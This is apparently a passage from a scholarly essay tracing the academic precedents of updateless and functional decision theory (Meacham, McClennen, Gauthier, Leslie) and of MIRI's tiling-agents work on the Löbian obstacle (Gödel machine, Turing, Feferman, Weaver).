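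If we replace *f* with the strategy, the run of the programs with the possible world, and M with the initial probability, the formula becomes McAllister's. The updateless part of the theory therefore meets the strictest standard for reinvention, since only the notation has to change. Unlike McClennen, Meacham said explicitly that the agent should maximize expected utility under her initial probabilities, and he pointed out that she needs no willpower and no earlier plan. He also noted that she still takes account of what she has learned. Her evidence doesn't affect how she ranks the strategies, but the top-ranked strategy may prescribe different acts for different evidence. Defenders of UDT need the same point whenever critics accuse them of ignoring the facts.

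Meacham's other cases depend on prediction, as Dai's do. In one, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would rather win 2 dollars than 1, and rather lose 1 than 2. She can expect to lose 7 dollars over the ten games. If she had chosen a strategy before hearing any predictions, she would have bet on the Yankees every time and could have expected to gain 7.

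Meacham's draft of the paper is dated 20 May 2009, twelve weeks before Dai's post. It contains the same formula, although Meacham then called the theory "committal". The article came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010, and the printed version reportedly lists 2008 as the year the journal received it. So Meacham was first, but Dai could not have read the article in print, and the date on a draft doesn't show that anybody outside Meacham's circle had seen it. Even a careful search might have missed the theory, because the paper is about binding and Meacham offered the theory near the end as a counterexample to someone else's claim. Most of what he wrote about the theory's independent interest is in a footnote.

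Dai was at a disadvantage because he didn't know the paper. Meacham's rule compared whole strategies from the start, so it never had the flaw that Dai found in UDT and repaired in February 2010, nine months after the date on Meacham's draft.

Meacham lacked an account of the agent as an algorithm. The colon in *ic*(*w* : CS) is a placeholder, and he offered two ways to fill it. In the evidential version it stands for ordinary conditional probability, and in the causal version for the probabilities of what following the strategy would cause. The evidential version makes the agent pay Omega, because her following a strategy of paying is excellent evidence that Omega predicted it. The causal version gives the same answer if her strategy can influence the prediction. But Meacham observed that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the player was born, a causal decision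 theorist who could bind herself would still take both boxes, since binding herself could not change the forecast. An agent that follows cohesive CDT therefore takes both boxes, while one that follows UDT takes only the closed box, provided that its mathematical intuition links its output to the forecast.

Meacham offered two definitions of the placeholder M. Dai interpreted it in a third way, as the logical consequences of an algorithm returning one output rather than another. But he didn't specify the mathematical intuition, so he left M undefined, and anyone who wants to calculate with UDT has to supply a definition.

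### Dai and his critics

In 2024 Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academics had neither adopted his ideas, including UDT, nor arrived at them independently. He wondered how large academia's blind spots were. A critic who knew the philosophical literature replied that UDT was not rigorous enough to discuss and that nobody had published a paper on it. The critic quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who doubted that these proposals were yet a genuine rival to CDT and EDT. The critic also said that two existing ideas, McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive theory, looked much the same. Wolfgang Spohn and Justin Fisher were also mentioned as precedents for the algorithmic part. Another participant asked in return why supporters of such a popular idea didn't know its academic relatives, when the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* covers resolute choice in its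 introductory article on dynamic choice.

Dai thought this was unfair. He granted that Meacham's theory seemed equivalent to CDT or EDT without updating. He thought he had come across it and forgotten it, and pointed out that it was published after his own post. But he saw it as only one component of UDT. He described his contribution as joining two ideas already under discussion on LessWrong, updatelessness and the view of the agent as an algorithm. He knew of no academic who had joined them before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory that cites Meacham and Spohn. He had assumed that its authors would have told him if their literature search had found anything very similar.

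This is a good answer about Meacham but a weaker one about McClennen, whose book was nineteen years old when Dai posted UDT. It also claims less than Dai's original complaint suggested. If the novelty lies in the combination, academics had arrived at the updateless half independently, one of them slightly before Dai. When the critic asked what was so special about combining the two, Dai said that the combination had seemed to solve many problems at once, but that he and others had then found more and more problems it didn't solve. By 2024 he regarded UDT as a promising direction for research and no longer as a good decision theory, and he said that nobody had found a rigorous version without serious open problems. That explains much of the philosophers' silence, even if they had no blind spot.

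### Do the objections to resolute choice apply to UDT?

If UDT belongs to an older family of theories, objections to those theories may apply to it too. The critic's impression was that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, or even incoherent as a rule based on preference. McClennen's resolute chooser follows her earlier plan even though, when the time comes to act, she would rather do something else. If she really prefers the alternative, it is hard to see why her earlier plan should outweigh that preference, and if she doesn't, she has no need to be resolute.

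This version of the objection doesn't apply to Dai's agent, because the agent doesn't form a second set of preferences after tails that the plan would have to override. It still ranks policies as it did before the toss, and it ranks paying highest. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes such behaviour as something like cooperation with one's past self, but Dai's agent doesn't see its past self as another party.

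But philosophers can restate the objection by asking why the agent should use probabilities it knows are out of date. Meacham had heard this complaint from several people. He answered that it begs the question if "reasonable" just means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, and that we should judge a rule by whether its advice is intuitively right. This answer helps with Eve, since almost everybody thinks she should stop eating. It helps less with counterfactual mugging, where many people find it absurd to hand over 100 dollars for the sake of a coin toss outcome that didn't happen.

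Meacham admitted that his rule, cohesive decision theory, has strange results. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the player can see a million dollars in one and a thousand in the other. The evidential version of his theory tells her to leave the thousand. He also described an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but will probably drink if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go. It ranks strategies by how well they would turn out if she followed them, even though she probably won't follow this one. This problem counts against UDT as advice to people who may not carry out the policy, but much less against UDT as a rule for a program that reliably follows the best policy.

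Wakker mentioned that resolute choice has a practical drawback, because a present decision can depend on everything that might have happened in the past but didn't. Machina had suggested that one could ignore events from long ago if their influence had faded. The problem is worse for Dai's agent, which Dai proposed should by default care about every mathematical structure, in case all of them exist. Machina's suggestion doesn't help there, because mathematical structures don't fade with time.

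Both theories also depend heavily on the agent's starting probabilities. If the builder of Dai's agent already knew that the coin had landed tails and put that knowledge into the agent's prior, the agent would refuse to pay. Meacham thought it arbitrary to use the probabilities a person happened to have first, and preferred those the person ought to have with no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one such set of probabilities.

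In the 2024 discussion, Dai suggested that people may resist paying because they seem to care more about themselves in the world they find themselves in than about their other versions in worlds they once thought possible. UDT can't represent this preference, because its utility function covers whole programs and doesn't mark any place in them as "here". Dai said that he had made this assumption without fully intending to, and that he didn't know how to drop it and keep the theory's advantages. He was unsure whether he would pay Omega himself, but more confident that people should build AIs that pay. The critic answered that whether it is rational to be updateless is a separate question from whether to build updateless machines, and that people on LessWrong often confused the two.

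## Was functional decision theory a new theory?

In a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) mention that their preferred version of functional decision theory (FDT) ranks whole policies, as UDT and Meacham's cohesive theory do. Ranking policies was not new in 2017. Most of the paper instead addresses what an agent should suppose when it asks what would happen if it chose a given option.

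### What the agent supposes

An agent that follows CDT supposes that only its act and the act's effects change. An agent that follows FDT supposes that the function it computes, a fixed rule that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act, gives a different output. If the output changes, so do accurate predictions of it and the choices of anyone else who computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7,336, the other almost certainly does too. If both calculators happen to be pink, though, painting one green would not change the other's color.

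The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows what difference this makes. In the version given by Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, two prisoners get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Let *q* be the probability that the copy confesses. A prisoner who follows CDT expects 5*q* years if she confesses, and if she stays silent she expects

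10*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 9*q*

years. Confessing saves her 1 + 4*q* years whatever *q* is, so she confesses. Her copy does the same, and they serve 5 years each.

A prisoner who follows FDT doesn't hold *q* fixed. If her function returned "confess", it would return "confess" for the copy too, and she would serve 5 years. If it returned "stay silent", she would serve 1 year, so she stays silent.

EDT gives the same answer, because her silence is good news about what the copy will do. But EDT and FDT disagree about the "smoking lesion" problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent that follows EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. An agent that follows FDT smokes, because the lesion neither computes nor predicts its decision. It also takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, although Allan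 Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both.

Yudkowsky had defended this combination in 2010, when he proposed timeless decision theory. In that theory, the agent already chose as if it were determining the output of an abstract computation, but it still updated on what it saw. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes functional decision theory as the successor to timeless decision theory and a generalization of updateless decision theory.

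Because FDT is also updateless, it gives unusual answers in two more problems. One is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the player to leave the thousand after seeing both boxes full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes, but a follower of FDT leaves the thousand even after seeing the million, because that policy is better when judged before the player sees the boxes.

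The other is blackmail. The victim can pay one dollar to stop a ruinous secret from coming out. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows she will never face such a threat again. A follower of CDT pays, but a follower of FDT refuses and accepts ruin, because if her function returned "refuse", she would probably not have been blackmailed.

### Dispositions and commitments

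The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed something similar in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). On his view, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and it is rational to act on such a disposition. He called a person who chooses this way a constrained maximizer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates the idea in terms of plans: if following a plan maximizes expected utility at one time, one should carry it out when the time comes.

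Gauthier's recommendation in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on when one judges the plan. Before the prediction, the best plan is to leave the thousand dollars, whether or not the boxes are transparent, but afterwards it is to take both boxes. Greene points out that Gauthier's proposal doesn't specify when to judge the plan. If one judges it early enough, the theory agrees with FDT about the transparent boxes and about blackmail, where a known disposition to refuse deters blackmailers.

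Gauthier later retreated from part of this. He came to think that carrying out a plan is rational only if doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. A player who leaves the thousand and gets a million passes this test, but a victim who accepts ruin to save a dollar fails it.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair Gauthier's formulation. Fisher also evaluated dispositions. He thought intuitions about cases could not settle the dispute with CDT, and defended his theory by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. An agent following it should leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem and refuse the blackmailer, provided it already had its disposition when the other party made the prediction. On LessWrong, one commenter objected that Fisher's agent would take both boxes if the predictor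 had made its forecast before the agent existed, and another replied that Fisher had already addressed this.

In an article published online in 2011 and in print in 2012, Wolfgang Spohn argued that even causal decision theorists should take only the closed box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says Spohn thinks people should bind themselves to do so before they know whether they will ever face the problem. Spohn evaluates an early commitment, and his reasoning would also favour committing to leave a visible thousand and to refuse blackmailers, as long as the commitment came early enough to affect what they did.

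Gauthier, Fisher and Spohn can therefore reach FDT's answers, but only because a disposition or commitment can influence the people who predict it. FDT doesn't require this influence. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man wonders whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. A follower of FDT therefore has children. The man's disposition could not have influenced his father, so a theory that considers only the effects of his own disposition doesn't give him this reason to have children. Schwarz meant the case as an objection to FDT, and it is an awkward one, but it also shows that FDT differs from Gauthier's and Fisher's theories.

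### Hofstadter and Leslie

Other writers had already analyzed choices without relying on this kind of influence. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used his column in *Scientific American* to describe "superrational" players, who assume that everyone as rational as they are will reach the same answer to the same problem. They therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. With Schwarz's prison sentences, they would compare 5 years with 1 year, as a follower of FDT does. Hofstadter was evaluating an answer that all the players share, which is close to evaluating the output of a function. But his argument applies to players in the same position, so it doesn't cover cases where one party makes a threat or a prediction and the other responds.

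The philosopher John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, came much closer to functional decision theory. He imagined a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he has a double who does everything he does. By throwing a stone at a bird, he makes it certain that the double throws one too, although he doesn't cause the double to do anything. He called this relation "quasi-causation" and argued that it is just as good as causation for getting things done.

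Leslie then supposed that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a computer replica of him, faster than he runs himself. If he takes the thousand dollars, he quasi-causes the replica to have already taken a simulated thousand, and the predictor will have seen this and left the other box empty. So he takes only the closed box. He cooperates with a replica in a prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. The replica need not be exact. If the prisoners win minutes of freedom, and confessing adds only one minute to the million that a prisoner would otherwise get, the replica only has to match him more than 50.00005 percent of the time. Leslie also used the idea to explain why it can be rational to vote in an election that one vote won't decide, since one person's decision to vote makes it likely that similar people will vote too. Yudkowsky and Soares claim the same advantage for FDT.

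Leslie also drew the distinction that FDT's treatment of smoking relies on. He wrote that quasi-causation connects two people's behaviour when similar factors produce it, but doesn't extend to the factors themselves. If a gene leads people to smoke and also gives them a disease, a smoker doesn't quasi-cause his identical twin to fall ill. So 19 years before Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, Leslie had an argument for taking only the closed box that didn't also require giving up smoking.

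Leslie evaluated acts, counting their quasi-effects as consequences. He didn't consider a player who can already see the million, or a victim of blackmail, and his account doesn't settle either case because it doesn't rank policies. He also offered no formula, and he used "replica" loosely enough to include wolves in a pack and let readers include bouncing marbles if they wished. Yudkowsky and Soares replaced resemblance with a more definite condition, that two systems compute the same function. But the idea that one's choice can settle what a duplicate does without causing it had already appeared in 1991 in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal.

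### The referee report

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his main complaints on his blog. He had recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

One of Schwarz's six complaints was that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and Gauthier's, and that the paper mentioned neither. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares posted online does name Gauthier, along with Spohn, Meacham, Dai and others, in a sentence about people who had explored similar ideas, so Schwarz may have read a different version. But it cites a 1994 work by Gauthier rather than his earlier book, and by 1994 he had given up the view that most resembles FDT. The sentence doesn't mention Fisher, Hofstadter or Leslie.

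Ignorance may not explain the omission of Fisher. When someone on LessWrong asked whether Yudkowsky's theory did anything that Fisher's didn't, another participant said that Yudkowsky had already answered that question in detail. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the same forum, also pointed out that an academic philosopher already held that one should ask which decision theory gives the best results. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the literature were "completely legitimate", although he found the criticisms of FDT itself unpersuasive. Another defender of the theory said that the paper was poorly situated in the philosophical literature because it was written by AI researchers who didn't know that literature well.

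Schwarz gave more space to the paper's lack of clarity, which also makes it harder to say how new the theory is. In much of the paper, he wrote, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to ask what would happen if the agent took only one box. Causal decision theorists such as Gibbard and Harper ask the same question, so FDT would be a special case of CDT with an odd view of the answer. If the player can see that the second box is empty, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold that she would get a million if she took only that box, but in ordinary English she would get an empty box. Elsewhere they ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Schwarz advised them to keep to that question, because FDT is a rival to CDT only on this reading.

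He also thought FDT's advice about blackmail and transparent boxes was "insane", but he admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises. This disagreement was not why he recommended against publishing the paper as it stood.

Philosophers did publish the theory when Soares and Levinstein presented it differently. A later version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. In it, they say that Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier proposed related ideas, and they concentrate on problems in which FDT's advice is easy to work out. In the main problem, a traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be in. She can stay, or pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo. If she follows CDT, she can't settle on either, because the surer she is that she will choose one, the better the other looks. If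 she follows FDT, she sees that Death will be waiting whichever output her decision function gives, so she stays and saves the dollar.

### What was left for FDT to add

Greene calls the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham "success-first", because all three wanted to tie rationality more closely to doing well. He compares decision theory to a drug trial. If the trial varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both of Newcomb's boxes does better, but if it varies the theory the players follow, taking only the closed box does better. Greene thinks FDT has the same motivation as Meacham's theory and might fix a flaw in it. On the causal version of Meacham's theory, the player must judge her strategy as if she had no evidence, even about the date. If she gives a probability below about 0.001 to the prediction not having been made yet, she takes both boxes. FDT avoids this problem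 because the output of a function has no date.

Theories with the same motivation can also face the same objections. Schwarz groups FDT with Fisher's and Meacham's theories and doubts that their followers do better in general. He imagines a demon who puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Those people leave with $1,001,000, while followers of FDT leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. This would exclude Schwarz's demon, but Schwarz had already complained in his report that this standard of fairness was tailored to FDT.

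What remains for FDT is a particular way of calculating expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

where *o* is a possible outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, and the arrow stands for the supposition that the agent does *a*. The arrow is a placeholder, like Meacham's colon and Dai's M, and EDT, CDT and FDT each fill it differently. For FDT it means a change in the output of a mathematical function, together with everything that depends on that output. None of the academic precedents contains this proposal. Leslie had the dependence without the function or the policies, and Meacham had the policies without the dependence. Dai had sketched the combination in 2009, so it was new to philosophy but not to LessWrong.

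Yudkowsky and Soares did not say how to calculate with the new supposition. If a function returns "take one box" for a given input, that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that it returns "take both" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. Schwarz pointed out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By the reasoning of a proof by contradiction, if the function had returned "take both", the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars, or a round square. He also asked whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If it doesn't, it might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

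Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT was the lack of a satisfactory account of what would follow if a function gave an output it cannot give. They called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is imperfect because a mathematician can weigh the evidence for and against a conjecture without knowing what would be true if a false one held, while an FDT agent has to work out what would follow from every output, including the impossible ones.

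Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This would avoid the impossibility, but it would also bring FDT closer to the older theories about dispositions. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered something similar, in which the agent imagines running a different function, but they rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone predicting its actual function made the matching prediction, which brings back the original difficulty.

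Soares and Levinstein added that a complete theory would need a measure of how similar two algorithms are. They left both problems to future work, so the part of FDT that the older academic theories lack remained undefined. Abram Demski, who worked on the problem at MIRI, later wrote that logical induction had so far yielded only something closer in spirit to EDT. He considered the difficulty very serious, though he thought it would eventually arise for CDT and EDT too.

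## Did the work on self-modifying agents repeat the Gödel machine and older logic?

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own program, and its makers want every later version to stay safe. An obvious precaution is to let it adopt a new version only after proving that the change is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this precaution in a 2013 MIRI draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors of its own kind, so that its design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. They found that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

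The work on self-modifying agents has two obvious candidates for precedents. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so would help. Since the 1930s, logicians had also been studying theories that can prove other theories consistent.

### From "T proves it" to "it is true"

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the problem for a simple kind of agent. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The proof must be in some formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested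 action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that the agent's choices never have lower expected utility than its default.

Now the untrusted component suggests that the agent replace itself with a successor built in the same way. The agent needs a proof in T that this is a good idea, and the natural proof goes like this:

1. The successor will depart from its own default only if T proves that the alternative is at least as good.
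2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's, so the agent loses nothing by replacing itself.

The agent can learn how its successor works by reading the source code. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can also prove how the two defaults compare, which is a fact about the environment. The difficult step is proving that whatever T proves is true. The designers may believe this, but the agent acts only on proofs in T, so it would have to prove it in T.

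The agent can't avoid this by checking the successor's proofs one at a time. It has to decide whether to build the successor before it knows what the successor will see, and a successor worth building may find proofs that the agent could not have found. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the general problem as reasoning reliably about future versions of oneself that are far more intelligent. The problem is the same whatever the agent values. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports a similar point from the safety researcher Ramana Kumar, who thinks one can mostly set aside questions of right and wrong when working on such technical problems.

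### Löb's theorem

Let Prov(φ) stand for the statement "T proves φ". The agent needs T to prove

Prov(φ) → φ

where φ says that the action the successor takes is at least as good as its default. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T contains basic arithmetic and proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it proves the statement anyway.

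The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ, and add "not φ" to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. It also proves that if T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T cannot produce a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since "not φ" contradicts T, T proves φ.

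The agent needs to trust T about every action its successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove that every possible action, however disastrous, is at least as good as the successor's default. A designer could instead construct a theory with an axiom stating that the theory's own proofs are reliable, including proofs that use this axiom, but such a theory is inconsistent and proves every statement. If the designer uses ZFC, the natural proof fails and the agent rejects a successor that its designers can see is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

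Fallenstein and Soares describe a case in which the Löbian obstacle helps. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting, because it can't assume that its later self's proofs are sound, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle therefore has to avoid reintroducing this procrastination.

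### Trust that runs out

The simplest way round, which Fallenstein and Soares credit to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is for each agent to trust only a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC. For each *n*, let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom

for every number *k*, if Tₙ proves φ(*k*), then φ(*k*)

for each formula φ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can complete the natural proof for a successor that reasons in T₆. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is back to plain ZFC and has nothing weaker in the sequence to trust.

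Alan Turing had built such sequences in his Princeton dissertation, published in 1939 as "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals". He started with a theory, added the statement that it was consistent, and repeated this with each enlarged theory. After all the finite stages, he combined their axioms and continued. He numbered the stages with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Turing wanted to know how much of Gödel's incompleteness this method could overcome.

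In 1962 Solomon Feferman studied the effect of adding a stronger statement at each stage, the uniform reflection principle, which is the axiom displayed above. The sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … is therefore the beginning of one of Feferman's progressions, in nearly the same notation, with set theory instead of arithmetic as the base theory.

Fallenstein and Soares cite Löb's paper but neither Turing nor Feferman. They may still have known this work, since the idea of moving from a theory to a stronger one that justifies it is standard in logic. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers called the need for such levels folklore. The omission also did little harm, because Fallenstein and Soares presented the sequence of theories as the simplest thing to try and said that it wasn't a satisfactory solution.

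Turing and Feferman went up the sequence to prove more and more, whereas a self-modifying agent has to come down it. Starting at an infinite stage doesn't let the agent rewrite itself forever, because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. An agent at the first infinite stage can appoint a successor at any finite stage, so it need not decide in advance how many rewrites to allow. But if it chooses the millionth stage, its successor has only a million rewrites left.

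A 2013 MIRI report by Benja Fallenstein went further, with an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory proves that the next is reliable in a limited sense. No progression built up from a base theory contains an endless descent like this. The proof of reliability covers only statements that some computer-checkable property holds at every step. If the environment is computable, "for every time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to *t*" is such a statement.

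Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can be put into the same form if the agent discounts the future. If the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the weights on later steps have a finite sum, the agent can calculate, after any number of steps, the most that the rest of the future could add. A claim about two infinite futures then becomes a claim about every finite stretch of them. An agent that reasons this way can approve one rewrite after another indefinitely. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) restates the main proof in terms of causal graphs and simplifies its conditions.

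Fallenstein and Kumar later worked on implementing the older idea in software. Their tool is part of HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. It lets a user infer φ from "φ is provable", assuming that a sufficiently large infinite set exists. Open Philanthropy's reviewer thought the tool went beyond Barras's earlier work.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) had a more ambitious aim than safe self-modification. He wanted a machine that could improve every part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. Its initial program contains a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre. The machine also has axioms describing its hardware, the costs and rewards of its actions, what its makers know about the environment, and its own initial program.

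The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and an attempted proof. It looks for a proof of a "target theorem", Schmidhuber's term for the claim that running the program now would bring higher utility than leaving the machine's code unchanged. Once it finds one, the machine runs the program. The new code may have a different proof searcher, or none.

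Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that any such rewrite is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. This is because the machine goes on searching if it leaves its code alone, so the value of leaving the code alone includes the value of any better rewrite the search would find. Suppose one rewrite is worth 10, and further searching would lead to another worth 13 after subtracting the time and resources used. Then leaving the code alone is worth at least 13, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and the machine will never prove it if the axioms are true.

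The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe is clearly related to the Gödel machine, and they give Schmidhuber largely adequate credit. They call their architecture very similar to his and take the term "target theorem" from him. The two architectures become essentially the same if the agent's default is to continue as an agent of the same kind.

### Did they find a gap in it?

Fallenstein and Soares claim that the Gödel machine also runs into the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine that considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same theory can't prove that the theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that its successor will act on a proof of something false. They also see a difficulty in comparing any rewrite with carrying on unchanged. An inconsistent theory can prove any policy best, including the one that really is. Since the machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent,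 it can't rule out that its unchanged self will find a faulty proof and adopt the best possible policy by luck. It therefore can't prove that a given rewrite would do better than carrying on unchanged.

This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem. He showed that a rewrite is optimal if the machine proves a target theorem, but not that the machine will ever prove one. He also said that it must ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove, and mentioned pathological environments and utility functions in which it would never find a proof. Fallenstein and Soares add the suggestion that trouble arises even in an ordinary case, when a rewrite would change something minor and keep the machine's way of reasoning.

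They show that their own proof fails for the Gödel machine, but other proofs may exist, so they don't quite establish that such rewrites are impossible. Suppose the machine can prove that a new version would take exactly the same actions while using less electricity. It can then conclude that the new version is better without judging whether those actions are wise, so it doesn't need to trust T. The obstacle blocks rewrites that the machine can justify only by trusting its successor's proofs. These probably include most of the interesting ones, since a successor that reasons better will do things its predecessor can't foresee.

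Schmidhuber answered worries about unprovable improvements by saying that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. The Löbian obstacle weakens this answer, because people who believe that T proves only truths can see that the successor is safe, though T can't prove it. Their belief goes beyond T, and adding it to T as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, as in Turing's progression. Turing thought that the choice to move to a stronger theory relied on a mathematician's intuition.

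So the criticism identifies a real limitation, which Schmidhuber's general caveat about unprovable improvements already covered. The limitation matters more to MIRI, which wanted assurance that a machine would keep improving safely through many generations, than to someone who only wants the machine never to make a rewrite that its axioms show to be harmful.

### Weaver's reply

Academic mathematicians could at least have learned of the problem early, since one of them replied within the year. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, asked whether the formal system could be designed to avoid the difficulty. He called a rational agent's inability to affirm the soundness of its own system an "unhappy but familiar phenomenon".

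Weaver considers a machine that may perform an action only after proving a certain statement. A second machine using the same formal system has already proved it. The first machine can't act on that fact alone, because inferring the statement from the existence of a proof would require it to affirm that the system is sound. It can only fetch the proof and check it line by line, and the proof might be astronomically long even if there is a short proof that it exists.

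He thought that changing the conditions under which the machine may act was an easy way to deal with the paradoxes about trust. As a more general remedy, he extended ordinary arithmetic with a predicate for "assertible", which roughly means that one is entitled to assert a statement. He argued that such a system effectively verifies its own soundness as long as what it proves about arithmetic is true.

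Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. Weaver's system therefore has to express its soundness in terms of what is assertible. A designer who wants the button pressed may reasonably ask whether an assertible claim that the agent acts on is guaranteed to be true. Even so, Weaver's reply shows that a specialist could recognize the logical difficulty at once and still think the puzzles about agents were worth a paper.

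Contributors to LessWrong have also repeated one another. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a LessWrong post, starts from a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. It shows that the program cannot prove itself safe, and that a small change restores the program's trust in itself. The writer acknowledges that someone had made the same point 13 years earlier, and asks readers for references to the literature.

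### Probability in place of truth

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried another way round the obstacle in a 2013 draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". The background is Alfred Tarski's theorem of the 1930s that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own statements. If it could, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Christiano and his co-authors gave up on truth and asked whether an agent could at least know its own probabilities. They required that if the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the agent is certain that it does:

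*a* < P(φ) < *b* implies P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

The liar sentence, here a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < ½", no longer leads to a contradiction. If P(G) were below ½, the agent would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, the agent would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½. The agent can place P(G) within any interval around ½, however narrow, but it can't tell whether P(G) is slightly below ½. Christiano and his co-authors proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities with this property exists, but their proof doesn't give a way to compute one.

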